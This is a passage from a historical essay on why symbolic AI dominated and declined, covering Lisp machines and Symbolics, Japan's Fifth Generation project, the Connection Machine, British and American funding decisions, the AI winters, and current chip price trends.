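A Lisp program keeps most of its data in lists built from small cells. Each cell holds the address of an item and the address of the next cell. The PDP-10 suited this well because its addresses were 18 bits long, so both fitted into one 36-bit word. But 18 bits can address only 262,144 words, a little over a megabyte, and a program had to fit its rules, data and working lists into that space.

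At first the price of memory was as tight a limit as the length of an address. Tom Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway had a prototype Lisp computer running at MIT's AI Laboratory by 1974. Knight told Phillips in an interview that memory then cost one or two cents a bit, or roughly $80,000 to $170,000 a megabyte. As memory became cheaper, short addresses became the main obstacle. The Symbolics 3600, the best-known commercial Lisp machine, had 28-bit addresses and could address a thousand times as many words as a PDP-10. According to Gabriel's *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* (1985), the 3600's system software alone took up about five million words, nearly twenty times the PDP-10's address space.

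Lisp also made ordinary computers check data types while a program ran, because a Lisp variable can hold a number at one moment and a list at the next. To add x and y, the computer has to check their types, fetch the two values, add them, and often find memory for the result. Programmers could skip most of this by declaring that x and y were always whole numbers, but a mistaken declaration could produce wrong answers. The 3600 attached a few extra bits, called a tag, to every word to record its type. The hardware added the two numbers while it checked their tags, and a slower routine took over if either was not a whole number. Programmers got the speed without the declarations or their risk of wrong answers.

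A third source of delay was reclaiming memory. Lisp programs create new cells constantly, and programmers never have to mark old ones as finished. Instead, the garbage collector finds cells that nothing refers to any more and reuses their space. On an ordinary computer, the collector usually stopped the program while it worked, sometimes for a long time. The 3600's tags marked which words were addresses, and its hardware checked addresses as the program read them, so the collector could work in small steps while the program ran. The machine also produced less garbage. It stored ordinary numbers inside the word, and two bits in each word could indicate that the next item of a list was in the next word, which halved the memory such a list needed.

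Finally, researchers had to share their computers. Gabriel found that the waiting time on Stanford's KL-10 rose in proportion to the number of programs competing for it. A Lisp machine served one person and had a graphics screen, windows and a mouse. The usual terminal at MIT in 1974 showed 24 lines of text, often in capitals only.

### What the special hardware gained

Between 1981 and 1984 Gabriel collected timings of the same small programs on dozens of Lisp systems. Four of the programs compute the same function, called TAK, in different ways. The basic version makes about 64,000 function calls and does only simple arithmetic. Of the other three, one passes values through shared variables, one leaves functions by a non-local exit instead of a normal return, and one counts with lists instead of numbers.

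| Machine (times in seconds) | Basic version | Shared variables | Emergency exits | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics 3600, with instruction pre-fetch unit | 0.43 | 2.30 | 5.04 | 4.95 |
| VAX-11/780 | 1.83 | 4.11 | 8.09 | 7.34 |
| Sun workstation | 1.44 | 16.06 | 10.11 | 9.91 |
| Stanford's KL-10 | 0.48 | 3.50 | 2.85 | 2.81 |
| VAX 8600 | 0.45 | 1.41 | 2.32 | 2.03 |

The 3600 was 1.5 to 4 times as fast as the VAX-11/780 and 2 to 7 times as fast as the Sun. Among the largest general-purpose machines, the KL-10, which researchers had to share, was faster than the 3600 on two of the tests, and Digital's new VAX 8600 was clearly faster on three.

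These comparisons are a little unfair to the Lisp machine, because Digital compiled its versions for maximum speed and minimum safety, while the 3600 checked every type. On a VAX-11/780 running another Lisp system, the basic test took 2.1 seconds when the programmer had declared the numbers' types and 7.7 seconds when the computer had to discover them. The 3600 was about 18 times as fast as the VAX without declarations, and somebody still writing and debugging a program would have noticed most of that difference. Gabriel warned against ranking whole systems by one benchmark. He also had a commercial interest, having helped in 1984 to found Lucid, a company that sold Lisp for ordinary workstations, but manufacturers and users supplied many of the timings, which limits how far that interest could have affected them.

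### How long a fivefold advantage lasts

Suppose a special machine is five times as fast as an ordinary one of the same price, and ordinary machines double in speed every 18 months. Five is about 2.3 doublings, so the ordinary machine catches up after 2.3 × 1.5, or about three and a half years, if the special machine stays the same. The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Time until ordinary machines catch up |
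|---|---|
| The special machine never improves | 3.5 years |
| It never improves and also costs twice as much | 2 years |
| It never improves, and Lisp software for ordinary machines doubles in speed every four years | 2.5 years |
| It doubles in speed every three years | 7 years |

The third assumption is cautious. Gabriel saw some Lisp systems become two or three times as fast overall during the four years of his study, simply because their developers worked on them. The 3600 was about twice as fast as the VAX-11/780 on his tests, an advantage that would have lasted 18 months.

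A manufacturer can escape this arithmetic only by designing new machines as fast as its rivals do, and it needs sales to pay for them. Suppose a new processor costs $20 million to design. Symbolics built between 1,000 and 2,000 of its 3600s, so the design would have added $10,000 to $20,000 to the cost of each. A company selling 100,000 workstations would add $200 to the price of each. Withington, who worked at Symbolics when he wrote *The Lisp Machine* (1991), admitted that the small market always kept the hardware in Lisp machines a few generations behind that in ordinary computers. The 3600 also lost part of its advantage before it went on sale. Symbolics began work on it in 1980 and planned to ship it in July 1982, but it was still not ready that November.

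Prices show the same pressure. By Phillips's account, the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. If the ordinary computing power a dollar could buy doubled every 18 months, the price of a given amount would have fallen sixteenfold over the same period, from $140,000 to less than $9,000. Symbolics also improved its machines, so the comparison exaggerates the gap, but the company was plainly falling behind ordinary computers.

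### The rise and fall of Symbolics

Two companies came out of the MIT project in 1980. Greenblatt started Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), and most of the laboratory's other Lisp machine builders joined Symbolics, which had 21 founders, according to a student study by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues. Greenblatt wanted no outside investors. In *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Weinreb called this totally unrealistic for a computer hardware company, but he was a co-founder of Symbolics and not neutral. LMI sold about a dozen machines in its first year at $100,000 each, but had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. Symbolics raised venture capital early and sold shares to the public in 1984.

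The market for dedicated Lisp machines reached $200 million in 1986. Symbolics had 58% of it, LMI 13%, Texas Instruments 12% and Xerox 9%. Then the business shrank quickly. LMI went bankrupt in 1987, Xerox closed its AI spin-off in 1989 and Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp machine early in 1991. By that summer Symbolics was the only one left, at about a sixth of its former size, and it filed for bankruptcy in January 1993.

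Weinreb blamed workstations for the failure of Symbolics. lemonodor's *Why Did Symbolics Fail?* (2007) quotes his explanation that new techniques had produced Lisp systems for ordinary hardware which were "not quite as good as ours, but good enough for most purposes". Sun and Apollo workstations could also run a growing collection of other Unix programs. Phillips reports that a Symbolics machine was a much better tool for Lisp programmers but cost about twice as much as a Sun.

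Symbolics also made mistakes unrelated to Sun. In 1984 it began selling its next model before the machine was ready, which stopped orders for the current one. In 1986 it signed ten-year leases on offices it soon didn't need. Its engineers spread their efforts over displays, printers and other equipment. The chairman and the president resigned after a dispute over whether to concentrate on existing products or new designs. Many of its customers had bought machines in the excitement over AI without knowing what to do with them.

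Texas Instruments and Xerox were large companies that did not depend on venture capital or on Lisp, and they left the Lisp machine market too. Knight thought that Symbolics would probably have struggled even with better managers. Bad management therefore helps explain when and how Symbolics failed, but not why the whole industry disappeared.

It is harder to separate the effect of cheap rivals from that of falling demand for AI. Some customers moved their Lisp programs to Suns, using software from Lucid and other firms. But Lucid turned to C++, a language without Lisp's links to AI, and Symbolics later started rewriting its own products in C++ too. This suggests that cheap workstations were not the only cause of the Lisp machine's decline. Knight cited both pressure from Sun and a decline in government funding and purchasing. Most likely, customers who still wanted Lisp moved to workstations,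 while others stopped buying AI products altogether.

IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence* goes further, blaming special hardware for the crash of the expert-system market. This does not fit well with systems such as XCON, which ran on an ordinary VAX. By 1984 Gold Hill was also selling a version of Lisp for personal computers at $495, so owners who found a Lisp machine too expensive could have moved a useful system to a cheaper computer. They had stronger reasons to abandon their systems, such as the work of maintaining the rules.

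AI laboratories came to use both Lisp machines and general-purpose computers. The *KSL Brochure*, from the Stanford laboratory where much of the work on expert systems had continued, lists 34 Lisp machines from Texas Instruments and two from Symbolics, along with 80 Apple Macintoshes that did much of the routine work. Fifteen of the Macintoshes contained a Lisp processor on an extra board. By the late 1990s, software on a DEC Alpha, a general-purpose computer, could imitate the Symbolics hardware about as fast as the real chips had ever run.

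### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up a research institute in Tokyo, ICOT, to design a new generation of computers around logic programming. In a logic language such as Prolog, a programmer writes facts and rules, and the computer tries to prove a goal from them. The giraffe rules would work in Prolog almost unchanged, and Prolog would chain backward from the goal as MYCIN did. Each application of a rule or fact is one logical inference, and ICOT measured the speed of its machines in logical inferences per second.

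The planners aimed for between 100 million and a billion inferences a second. The best Prolog systems on large computers of the time managed tens of thousands. Ordinary progress, at one doubling every 18 months, would have made them about a hundred times faster in ten years, which was still at least 25 times too slow. ICOT tried to close the gap with parallel processing, in which many processors work on one proof. The institute first built single-user machines for logic programs, then linked 64 of their processors together, and finally worked with Japanese computer companies on five designs of "parallel inference machine". The largest had 512 processors, each capable of roughly half a million inferences a second.

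The government spent more than 50 billion yen on the project, or about $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. By 1992 the combined speed of the machines had passed 100 million inferences a second, the lower end of the target. This was a technical achievement, but the highest speeds came from simple test programs, and real programs ran slower because processors had to wait for one another. Meanwhile, Prolog compilers for ordinary workstations had improved so much that one fast workstation could roughly match one of ICOT's processors.

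Parallel processing also changed the programming language. Prolog tries one rule and, if the proof fails, goes back and tries another. This is awkward when hundreds of processors are working at once, so ICOT designed a language in which the program commits to a rule once the rule's opening conditions are met and never reconsiders. This made the work easier to divide among processors, but programmers had to write their own searches for alternatives, losing the automatic search that had made logic languages attractive for AI.

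Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the institute, observed in 1992 that critics had first called the project reckless and were now complaining that it had missed its grand goals. He and his colleagues maintained that they had set out to develop the basic technology of parallel logic programming and had done so. One of their programs, a theorem prover, settled several open questions about quasigroups, a kind of algebraic table. But the early plans had also raised the prospect of computers that would translate and hold conversations, and the project built nothing close to that.

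Phillips mentions two books by outside observers, whose explanations for the disappointment include excessive expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new type of research institute in Japan, and little enthusiasm among researchers. In one of them, J. Marshall Unger suggests that Japan's real motive was that Western computers handled Japanese writing poorly. Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck used the project to alarm American readers in a 1983 book, and the United States and Britain soon responded with programmes of their own.

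When the main project ended, ICOT spent two more years converting its software to run on ordinary computers and gave it away. The manufacturers did not turn the parallel inference machines into products. ICOT had more time and steadier funding than Symbolics, and it reached a speed that its planners had thought would transform AI, so a shortage of inferences per second is a poor explanation for what its programs could not do. The remaining problem was much like Lenat's, because somebody still had to write down the facts and rules.

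### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis, a student at MIT's AI Laboratory, began designing the Connection Machine in the early 1980s because he thought that ordinary computers became slower as they stored more knowledge. If a program holds a million facts about animals and has to find an animal with a long neck, dark spots and hooves, a single processor may have to look through a large share of the facts. Hillis wanted to give each concept its own small processor and connect it to related concepts. The program would send signals from "long neck", "dark spots" and "hooves", and the processor for "giraffe" would detect that it had received all three. The search would take about as many steps as there are links in the chain between concepts, however many facts the machine held.

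Hillis co-founded Thinking Machines, which delivered its first computers in the mid-1980s with support from DARPA. A full machine had 65,536 processors, each handling one bit at a time. The company rated its second model, the CM-2, at about 2,500 MIPS for typical work with whole numbers. Few AI laboratories could afford a full machine, but several, including SRI, received versions with 4,096 processors. By the company's rating, these should have delivered about 160 MIPS each.

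In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec described trying to move his robot program to a 4,096-processor CM-2 during a sabbatical at Thinking Machines in 1992. The program combined readings from a robot's sensors into a map of its surroundings, using one grid of data for the readings and another for the map. The CM-2 worked quickly when each processor needed data only from its neighbours. But the program repeatedly had to line up the two grids in different positions, which sent data all over the machine, and the processors spent much of their time waiting for it. Moravec tried half a dozen arrangements, and none got past the 40 MIPS mentioned earlier.

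Moravec reported that two workstations like the 20-MIPS Sparc-2 on his desk would have matched the CM-2 for his work, and that they were cheaper, always available and easier to program. He said that other users had the same experience and that the CM-2s in AI laboratories got very little use. The next model, the CM-5, linked ordinary workstation processors through a more flexible network and would have suited his work better, but the smallest one cost a few million dollars. When he needed more computing power for learning programs, he ran them on a few dozen of his colleagues' workstations over the holidays.

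Hillis did not design the machine for problems like robot mapping, so one program is weak evidence against his idea. But physical scientists became more natural customers than AI researchers, because in simulations of things like airflow each point depends mainly on its neighbours. Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Moravec drew a general rule from the special computers that robotics groups had built for vision. He recalled that they took about five years to become usable, and by then general-purpose computers offered the same power for less money.

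### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, even when they are no better than their rivals. Her main example is neural networks. Most of the necessary methods existed by the end of the 1980s, but a network has to multiply a great many numbers, and ordinary processors were slow at this because they fetched numbers from memory one after another. She argues that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it suited the machines and programming languages of the time.

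DENDRAL, MYCIN and XCON were all running on general-purpose computers before companies sold Lisp machines, so special hardware does not explain how symbolic AI came to dominate. AI researchers built that hardware because they already worked in Lisp. Ordinary computers later replaced Lisp machines because they had become fast enough to run Lisp well, so symbolic AI did not decline for lack of suitable hardware.

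General processors ran neural networks less efficiently than Lisp. NETtalk's VAX used about 50 instructions for each connection instead of three, so a machine without that overhead would have been about 17 times as fast. On Gabriel's tests, the 3600 was typically only about twice as fast as a VAX of the same model. But a factor of 17 is only about four doublings, or six years of progress in ordinary computers. Such a machine would have trained the digit reader of 1989 in about four hours instead of three days, but it would have brought the AlexNet of 2012 into reach only a few years earlier, not in the 1980s.

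Adding more multipliers could have gained much more than 17, but would have cost more. Hooker lists the Connection Machine and the Fifth Generation computers among the hardware that favoured logic programs and suited neural networks poorly, but this is only half right for the Connection Machine. In 1987 Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg used one to train NETtalk, which Rosenberg had helped to create, and reported speeds nearly twice those of a Cray-2 supercomputer. They found, as Moravec did, that communication between processors limited the speed. So within a year of the famous paper on backpropagation, there was a parallel machine that could train neural networks fast, but it cost millions of dollars.

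Software may have mattered more than processors in deciding what people tried. Hooker notes that AI students had to learn Lisp or Prolog until the mid-1990s, and that neural network researchers had no well-suited language until Matlab became available for the purpose in 1992. A student with a Lisp machine and tools for writing rules could produce something in an afternoon. This difference in software supports the explanation from academic fashion as much as it supports the hardware lottery. The lack of suitable software was not an absolute barrier, since by 1989 Symbolics itself was selling Plexi, a program for designing neural networks on its machines.

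Hooker's argument is strongest for the years after 2000, when researchers began training networks on graphics processors, chips made for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same job with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors. Part of that gap came from the time Google's thousand computers spent exchanging messages, not from the difference in chips, but even a small fraction of it would equal many years of ordinary progress.

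Those chips did not die out as Lisp machines did, because other customers paid for them. Perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines existed in 1988, and their buyers had to cover the full cost of each new design. Millions of people bought graphics processors to play games, which paid for a faster generation every year or two, and neural network researchers could buy the same chips for a few hundred dollars. Hooker also concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. There is some evidence about symbolic AI in the 1980s, because three kinds of hardware were designed for it and their users still had to write the knowledge by hand.

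## How government funders chose between methods

A few government agencies paid for most AI research in the 1970s and 1980s. If their officials preferred rules to learning, that preference could have determined which method won, whatever computers cost. Two decisions in the early 1970s, one British and one American, restricted AI, and two American decisions in the 1980s expanded it. The officials' reasons for each decision matter as much as the money.

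### Britain and the Lighthill report

In the early 1970s the AI researchers at Edinburgh wanted a PDP-10, the computer most American laboratories used, which was sold as the DEC-10. By Moravec's figures it would have cost at least $500,000, about £200,000 at the 1973 exchange rate. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), the Science Research Council, which gave grants to British universities, was worried about the cost of expanding AI.

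In September 1971 the council's chairman, Brian Flowers, approached James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his theory of aircraft noise, about an outside review. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the review was meant to help the council decide on applications for AI grants. Lighthill was supposed to be independent, but *What is science for* (Agar, 2020) shows that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Lighthill charged £491.40 for 39 days' work. In 1973 the council published his survey with replies from four other scientists, a collection now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

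Lighthill divided AI into useful automation, computer models of the brain and mind, and a "bridge" between the two that consisted mainly of building robots. He used "robots" to mean any program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played chess or stacked imaginary blocks. He found respectable progress in automation and in brain models, but very little in the bridge, which many AI researchers regarded as the core of their subject.

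Lighthill gave one general reason for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge grows far faster than the number of pieces. If a program that proves theorems can choose among ten inferences at each step, finding a proof of six steps may mean trying a million sequences, and a proof of nine steps a billion. A computer a thousand times faster therefore gains only three steps. In theorem proving, he wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

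Lighthill's argument is about computing power, but it counts against the view that expensive computing explains expert systems. If he was right, no affordable computer could have made general-purpose reasoning work, and programs would succeed only where people had supplied detailed knowledge. If such knowledge reduces the ten choices at each step to two, a million sequences are enough for a proof of about 20 steps, and a computer a thousand times faster can manage 30. Lighthill, whom many blame for stopping AI in Britain, praised DENDRAL for its use of detailed chemical knowledge, and was therefore recommending something close to expert systems.

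Lam (1990), a former civil servant, looked back on Lighthill's survey in *Lighthill 17 years on* and thought Lighthill had probably been right more often than wrong. He thought Lighthill was less right in refusing to treat AI as a single field that deserved its own research effort. Lighthill also seemed to him to have underestimated how much specialists' shortcuts would reduce searching. Cheaper computing had helped too.

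Lighthill was less reliable on learning. He thought a machine could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits, and he blamed the combinatorial explosion for that as well. But hidden Markov models avoid trying every combination, and Baker demonstrated Dragon, which used them, less than two years after Lighthill finished writing. Lighthill did see a role for theoretical work on neural networks, provided the researchers mastered the biological evidence.

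Lighthill's survey contained no costed recommendations, so nobody can compare the cuts that followed with what he wanted. Bundy (2019), who had arrived at Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971, recalls in *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* a drastic reduction in funding, in Britain and around the world. An introduction to the online edition of Lighthill and colleagues' work describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and funders, lasting almost a decade.

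Lam tried to explain why a fairly mild survey drew such a strong reaction. He had served on a government research board and on a jury at about the same time, and noticed that in both groups people without a firm opinion were grateful to anyone who had one. He thought the survey had the most influence on the great majority who had never read it.

In a 1982 letter, which is among the papers Agar studied, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh flourish by allowing the university to reorganise the work and sideline Michie. AI in Britain received large sums again only after Japan announced the Fifth Generation project. The Alvey programme, which began in 1983, was worth about £350 million, a little over half of it public money. It covered computing in general and included a section on "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

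### DARPA asks for military applications

In the 1960s, the American agency ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972) funded AI with few conditions. MIT's Project MAC, a computing laboratory that included Minsky's AI group, received about $3 million a year. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research that had no direct relationship to a military function. Congress soon relaxed the wording, but the agency continued to ask for practical applications. George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, expected researchers to explain in plain language what they were trying to do and who would care if they succeeded.

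These demands came from politics, not from the price of computing or the merits of learning, but they did influence which symbolic programs people wrote. Thomas Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that when funding for a robot project at SRI ran out, Peter Hart, one of its researchers, made a new reputation with PROSPECTOR, an expert system for geology. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford, which already preferred narrow problems, worked on interpreting sounds from underwater microphones used to detect ships and submarines.

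The agency's new priorities also affected research on learning. Its five-year speech programme, which cost about $15 million in total, ended in 1976, and Carnegie Mellon lost the support that had produced Harpy. Harpy had met the agency's goals and owed much to Dragon's statistical design. IBM continued its speech research with its own money.

### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

In 1983 DARPA returned to AI on a much larger scale with the Strategic Computing Initiative. It planned to spend $600 million in the first five years, and the programme eventually cost about $1 billion. DARPA promised Congress a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. It also paid for parallel computers, including Connection Machines, and for new microchips.

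Haigh writes that the programme rested on the assumption that existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once hardware improved. Funding was therefore based on an idea close to the compute explanation. The planners estimated that the vehicle's vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, when the best single computers managed 30 to 40 million. They proposed to keep the methods and use parallel machines to provide the extra speed.

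By 1987 the vehicle could follow a road at up to 20 kilometres an hour, but it had trouble with shadows and changes in the light. DARPA abandoned the project at the end of that year, partly because of budget cuts and partly because Jack Schwartz, the new head of the agency's computing office, had a low opinion of expert systems. According to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Haigh quotes, DARPA's leaders then turned to high-performance computing for science, and "numerical processing replaced logical processing as the defining goal".

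Faster hardware arrived during the programme, but most of the applications still disappointed. Speech recognition was an exception, where the contractors had changed their methods as well as their machines. These results suggest that buying hardware for methods that depended on hand-written knowledge was a poor way to spend a billion dollars. More compute might still have helped, because the parallel computers rarely reached their rated speed on real problems.

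DARPA also supported a smaller vehicle project at Carnegie Mellon, called Navlab. In 1989 a student there, Dean Pomerleau, trained a neural network to steer the vehicle using a camera image of only 30 by 32 points and readings from a laser rangefinder. The network had about 37,000 connections and learned from 1,200 simulated road scenes, each shown 40 times. At 50 instructions for each use of a connection, the training would take a 1-MIPS computer about a day, so a PDP-10 could have done it. The vehicle drove no faster than a slow walk, along one path in good weather. This fell short of what DARPA had promised the Army, but it was a learning program that worked on one of the agency's own problems.

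### The Neural Network Study of 1987 and 1988

The original Strategic Computing plan did not include neural networks. Another part of DARPA, the Tactical Technology Office, sponsored a study of them from October 1987 to February 1988. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory managed the study, and Bernard Widrow directed it. He had turned away from multilayer networks in the 1960s because he couldn't train them.

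The study compared the machines people used to simulate neural networks, from personal computers with extra circuit boards to Cray supercomputers and the Connection Machine. It measured how many connections each machine could store, which limits the size of a network, and how many it could process per second, which determines how long the network takes to learn. It put these figures on the same scale as estimates for animals such as the leech, the fly and the bee.

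Training NETtalk took nearly three days on a VAX. The fastest machines of the period, which processed 10 million connections per second, would have finished in eight minutes, but they would have needed about 240 years to train the image-recognition network AlexNet. Money could therefore speed up small experiments in 1988, but it couldn't have produced AlexNet's 2012 results any earlier.

Widrow's group concluded that neural networks were promising and that the available hardware was holding back important applications. It recommended support for theory, better simulators and hardware, and careful comparisons with established methods. Officials spoke of a programme of about $400 million over eight years, but DARPA started one worth about $33 million over 28 months. Much of the work compared methods on tasks such as recognising speech and sonar signals. The programme's funding came to about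 $14 million a year, while Strategic Computing's averaged $100 million a year.

### The dispute over AI winters

An "AI winter" is a period when AI loses funding and interest. In the usual account, which Senator repeated in 2026, there were two. The first lasted from the mid-1970s to 1980, after programs built on logic had failed to handle real problems. The Lighthill report marked its beginning. The second followed the collapse of expert systems in the late 1980s.

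In Communications of the ACM, Haigh argues that the first AI winter never happened and that AI research grew steadily through the 1970s. Part of his evidence is the growing place of AI in computer science teaching. In 1968 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, listed AI as an advanced elective and suggested that teachers might survey examples of successful programs. Ten years later it recommended an introductory elective, and by 1991 AI was one of ten subjects that every student was supposed to cover. Meanwhile, the number of American bachelor's degrees awarded in computer science each year rose from 2,388 to 15,121 in a decade. Mentions of artificial intelligence in books also rose steadily through the 1970s.

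Haigh does accept that there was a second AI winter. Mentions of AI and expert systems fell steeply in the 1990s, and attendance at AI conferences dropped from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. In 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the John McDermott who wrote XCON) had described such a collapse as a worst case and mentioned that some people were already calling it the "AI Winter". Even this winter wasn't universal, since AI publications and funding rose steadily in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

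Haigh's evidence is good on the size of the field but weaker on its budgets. A subject can gain students and textbooks while its best-known laboratories lose grants, and counting book mentions would not reveal those losses. British researchers had good reason to remember the 1970s as a winter, and so did the people who built SRI's robot. But Bundy's claim that the Lighthill report reduced funding across the world is hard to reconcile with the dates. Congress had its own reasons for the Mansfield Amendment, which it passed more than three years before the report appeared. Most plausibly, Britain had a real winter, a few American projects had a few bad years, and the field as a whole kept growing.

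Neither AI winter did much to settle the choice between rule-based systems and machine learning. The cuts of the 1970s hit robotics and general reasoning, and the researchers who lost that funding often moved to expert systems. The collapse of the late 1980s hit expert systems hardest, but DARPA was starting to fund neural networks at the same time.

### Whether funders led or followed

Neural networks received little government money between the decline of perceptron research and 1986, but they also had few results, few advocates and little computing power. Money should come before results if agencies led the field, and after results if agencies followed it, so the order of events helps to separate cause from effect.

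| Method | Results that outsiders could see | Large government programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | DENDRAL by the late 1960s, MYCIN's trial in 1979, XCON in 1980 | 1982 to 1984, in Japan, the US and Britain |
| Statistical speech recognition | Dragon in 1974, IBM's system by 1978 | DARPA's shared speech tests, mid-1980s |
| Neural networks trained by backpropagation | The *Nature* paper in 1986, NETtalk in 1987 | DARPA's programme, 1989 |

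In every row of the table, the big programmes came after the results. The table understates the funders' influence, though, because smaller government grants had paid for some of the early work. DENDRAL and MYCIN both relied on public money, and a method without early support may never produce the result that attracts a big programme.

Private spending is another check. By 1985, companies were investing about $1 billion a year of their own money in expert systems, according to Senator. Public enthusiasm influenced them, so they were not entirely independent judges, but they had a strong interest in finding something that worked. IBM and Bell Laboratories, which could ignore academic fashion, paid for the two most successful learning programs of the period. Haigh notes in another column in Communications of the ACM that IBM's speech group did not consider its work AI.

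Funders could also drive researchers away. Geoffrey Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on the "Star Wars" missile defence programme. He had studied AI at Edinburgh in the 1970s, so even the department at the centre of the Lighthill affair was still training neural network researchers.

The agencies' files would provide better evidence. Many well-argued proposals for learning research that reviewers turned down in the 1970s would show that the funders' taste was a cause, while hardly any would mean that officials were choosing from what researchers offered. Minsky turned down a joint paper with Werbos, not a grant application, so that rejection is weak evidence about the agencies. The funders' taste is also hard to separate from the researchers', because the agencies relied on leading researchers for advice. Newell, a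 founder of symbolic AI, chaired the group that set ARPA's goals for speech, and a programme manager who consulted such people would have heard little in favour of neural networks.

### What a funder could have bought in 1975

BBN's speech contract of the 1970s was worth just over $1 million. The same sum could have paid for a five-year programme of learning research, assuming $5 an hour for clerks and $30,000 a year for each researcher, including overheads.

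| Item | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A PDP-10 at the lower of Moravec's prices, shared with nobody else | $500,000 |
| Three researchers for five years | $450,000 |
| Typing 10 million words of text, at 50 words a minute | $17,000 |
| Copying 5,000 patient records onto standard forms, at half an hour each | $12,500 |

The total is just under $980,000, excluding electricity and the staff to run the machine. The computer could have trained NETtalk or the digit reader within about a month, and run the Leeds method or a decision tree on all the patient records in minutes. Ten million words is far fewer than the 100 million IBM acquired by transcribing legal documents for its antitrust defence, but it would have been enough to begin experiments with word counts.

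The money would not automatically have gone to backpropagation. Linnainmaa's thesis was in Helsinki and Werbos's was at Harvard, and an official would have needed luck to find either and see its use. Hidden Markov models and the Leeds method were easier to find, since ARPA had paid for the laboratory where Baker built Dragon, and de Dombal had published in the *British Medical Journal*.

A funder who doubted all the methods could have paid for a test instead. It could have given the same patient records to a team that wrote rules and a team that counted frequencies, held back some cases to test both, and published the scores. The cost was no obstacle, since the Leeds group had collected 600 records for its own program by 1972. DARPA organised shared tests of this kind for speech about ten years later, and rule-based recognisers soon lost ground.

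## Would hand-built methods return if computing stopped getting cheaper?

Computing became cheaper every decade from the 1960s on, and learning methods eventually took over. If researchers wrote rules in the 1970s because computing was expensive, rules might become attractive again once prices stopped falling. A compute stall is a period in which a fixed sum buys no more computing speed than it did the year before. During a stall, existing machines and trained models would keep working, factories could keep making the same chips, and anyone willing to spend more could still buy more computing.

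Computing became much cheaper during the 1970s and 1980s, but the amount each program used did not grow. If prices stopped falling now, compute per program could still rise for as long as budgets kept growing.

### Is a stall near?

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated that the performance per dollar of the AI chips companies bought each quarter rose by about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Until mid-2024 it grew only 6% a year, which could have looked like the start of a stall. Then Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most of the spending, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. The pace is similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but it is about 200 times as fast.

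These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets and the prices of chips rather than whole servers, and they end before the price rises of 2026. Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026) reports that many servers containing Nvidia's chips will cost over 15% more from early 2027, because memory has become so expensive. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in the price of renting an H100, a chip Nvidia launched in 2022. At Epoch's rate of improvement, a 15% rise cancels about four months of progress and a 40% rise about ten months.

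Forecasts for memory supply and prices differ. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, the chairman of the memory maker SK Hynix expects production to lag 20% behind demand until at least 2030. The head of the computer maker Acer thinks prices could level off in 2027 as cheap Chinese memory arrives, and analysts quoted in South Korea predict a large increase in supply in 2029. High prices during the shortage are also weak evidence for a return to rules, because they result from so many buyers wanting to train and run learned models.

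The longer-term evidence for a stall comes from manufacturing. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* uses the consultancy's own cost model to estimate that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make with one recent generation of technology and will cost about $11 with a coming one. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* says that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors for the same price about every two years, has already stalled by some measures. Chips can still improve by using each transistor better, which is one reason Epoch's figures kept rising.

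Prices could also fall without any better technology. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its revenue after the cost of production, so competition could in principle cut its prices to a quarter of their current level. That would equal two doublings of price-performance, or a little over three years of progress, but it could happen only once. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites an estimate that engineers could still pack 20 to 100 times as many transistors into a given space. At one doubling every 1.7 years, that leaves room for 7 to 11 years of growth, but denser chips don't improve price-performance if each transistor costs more.

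The difficulty of constructing data centres and supplying them with electricity may also slow the growth of computing. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* reports that most data centres take a year or two to build, and that very large ones, those needing more than a gigawatt of power, usually take longer. Meta expects one such site to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after it began. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, argues that growth in computing, investment and energy can probably continue until 2030, with shortages of chips or power among the most credible reasons it might not.

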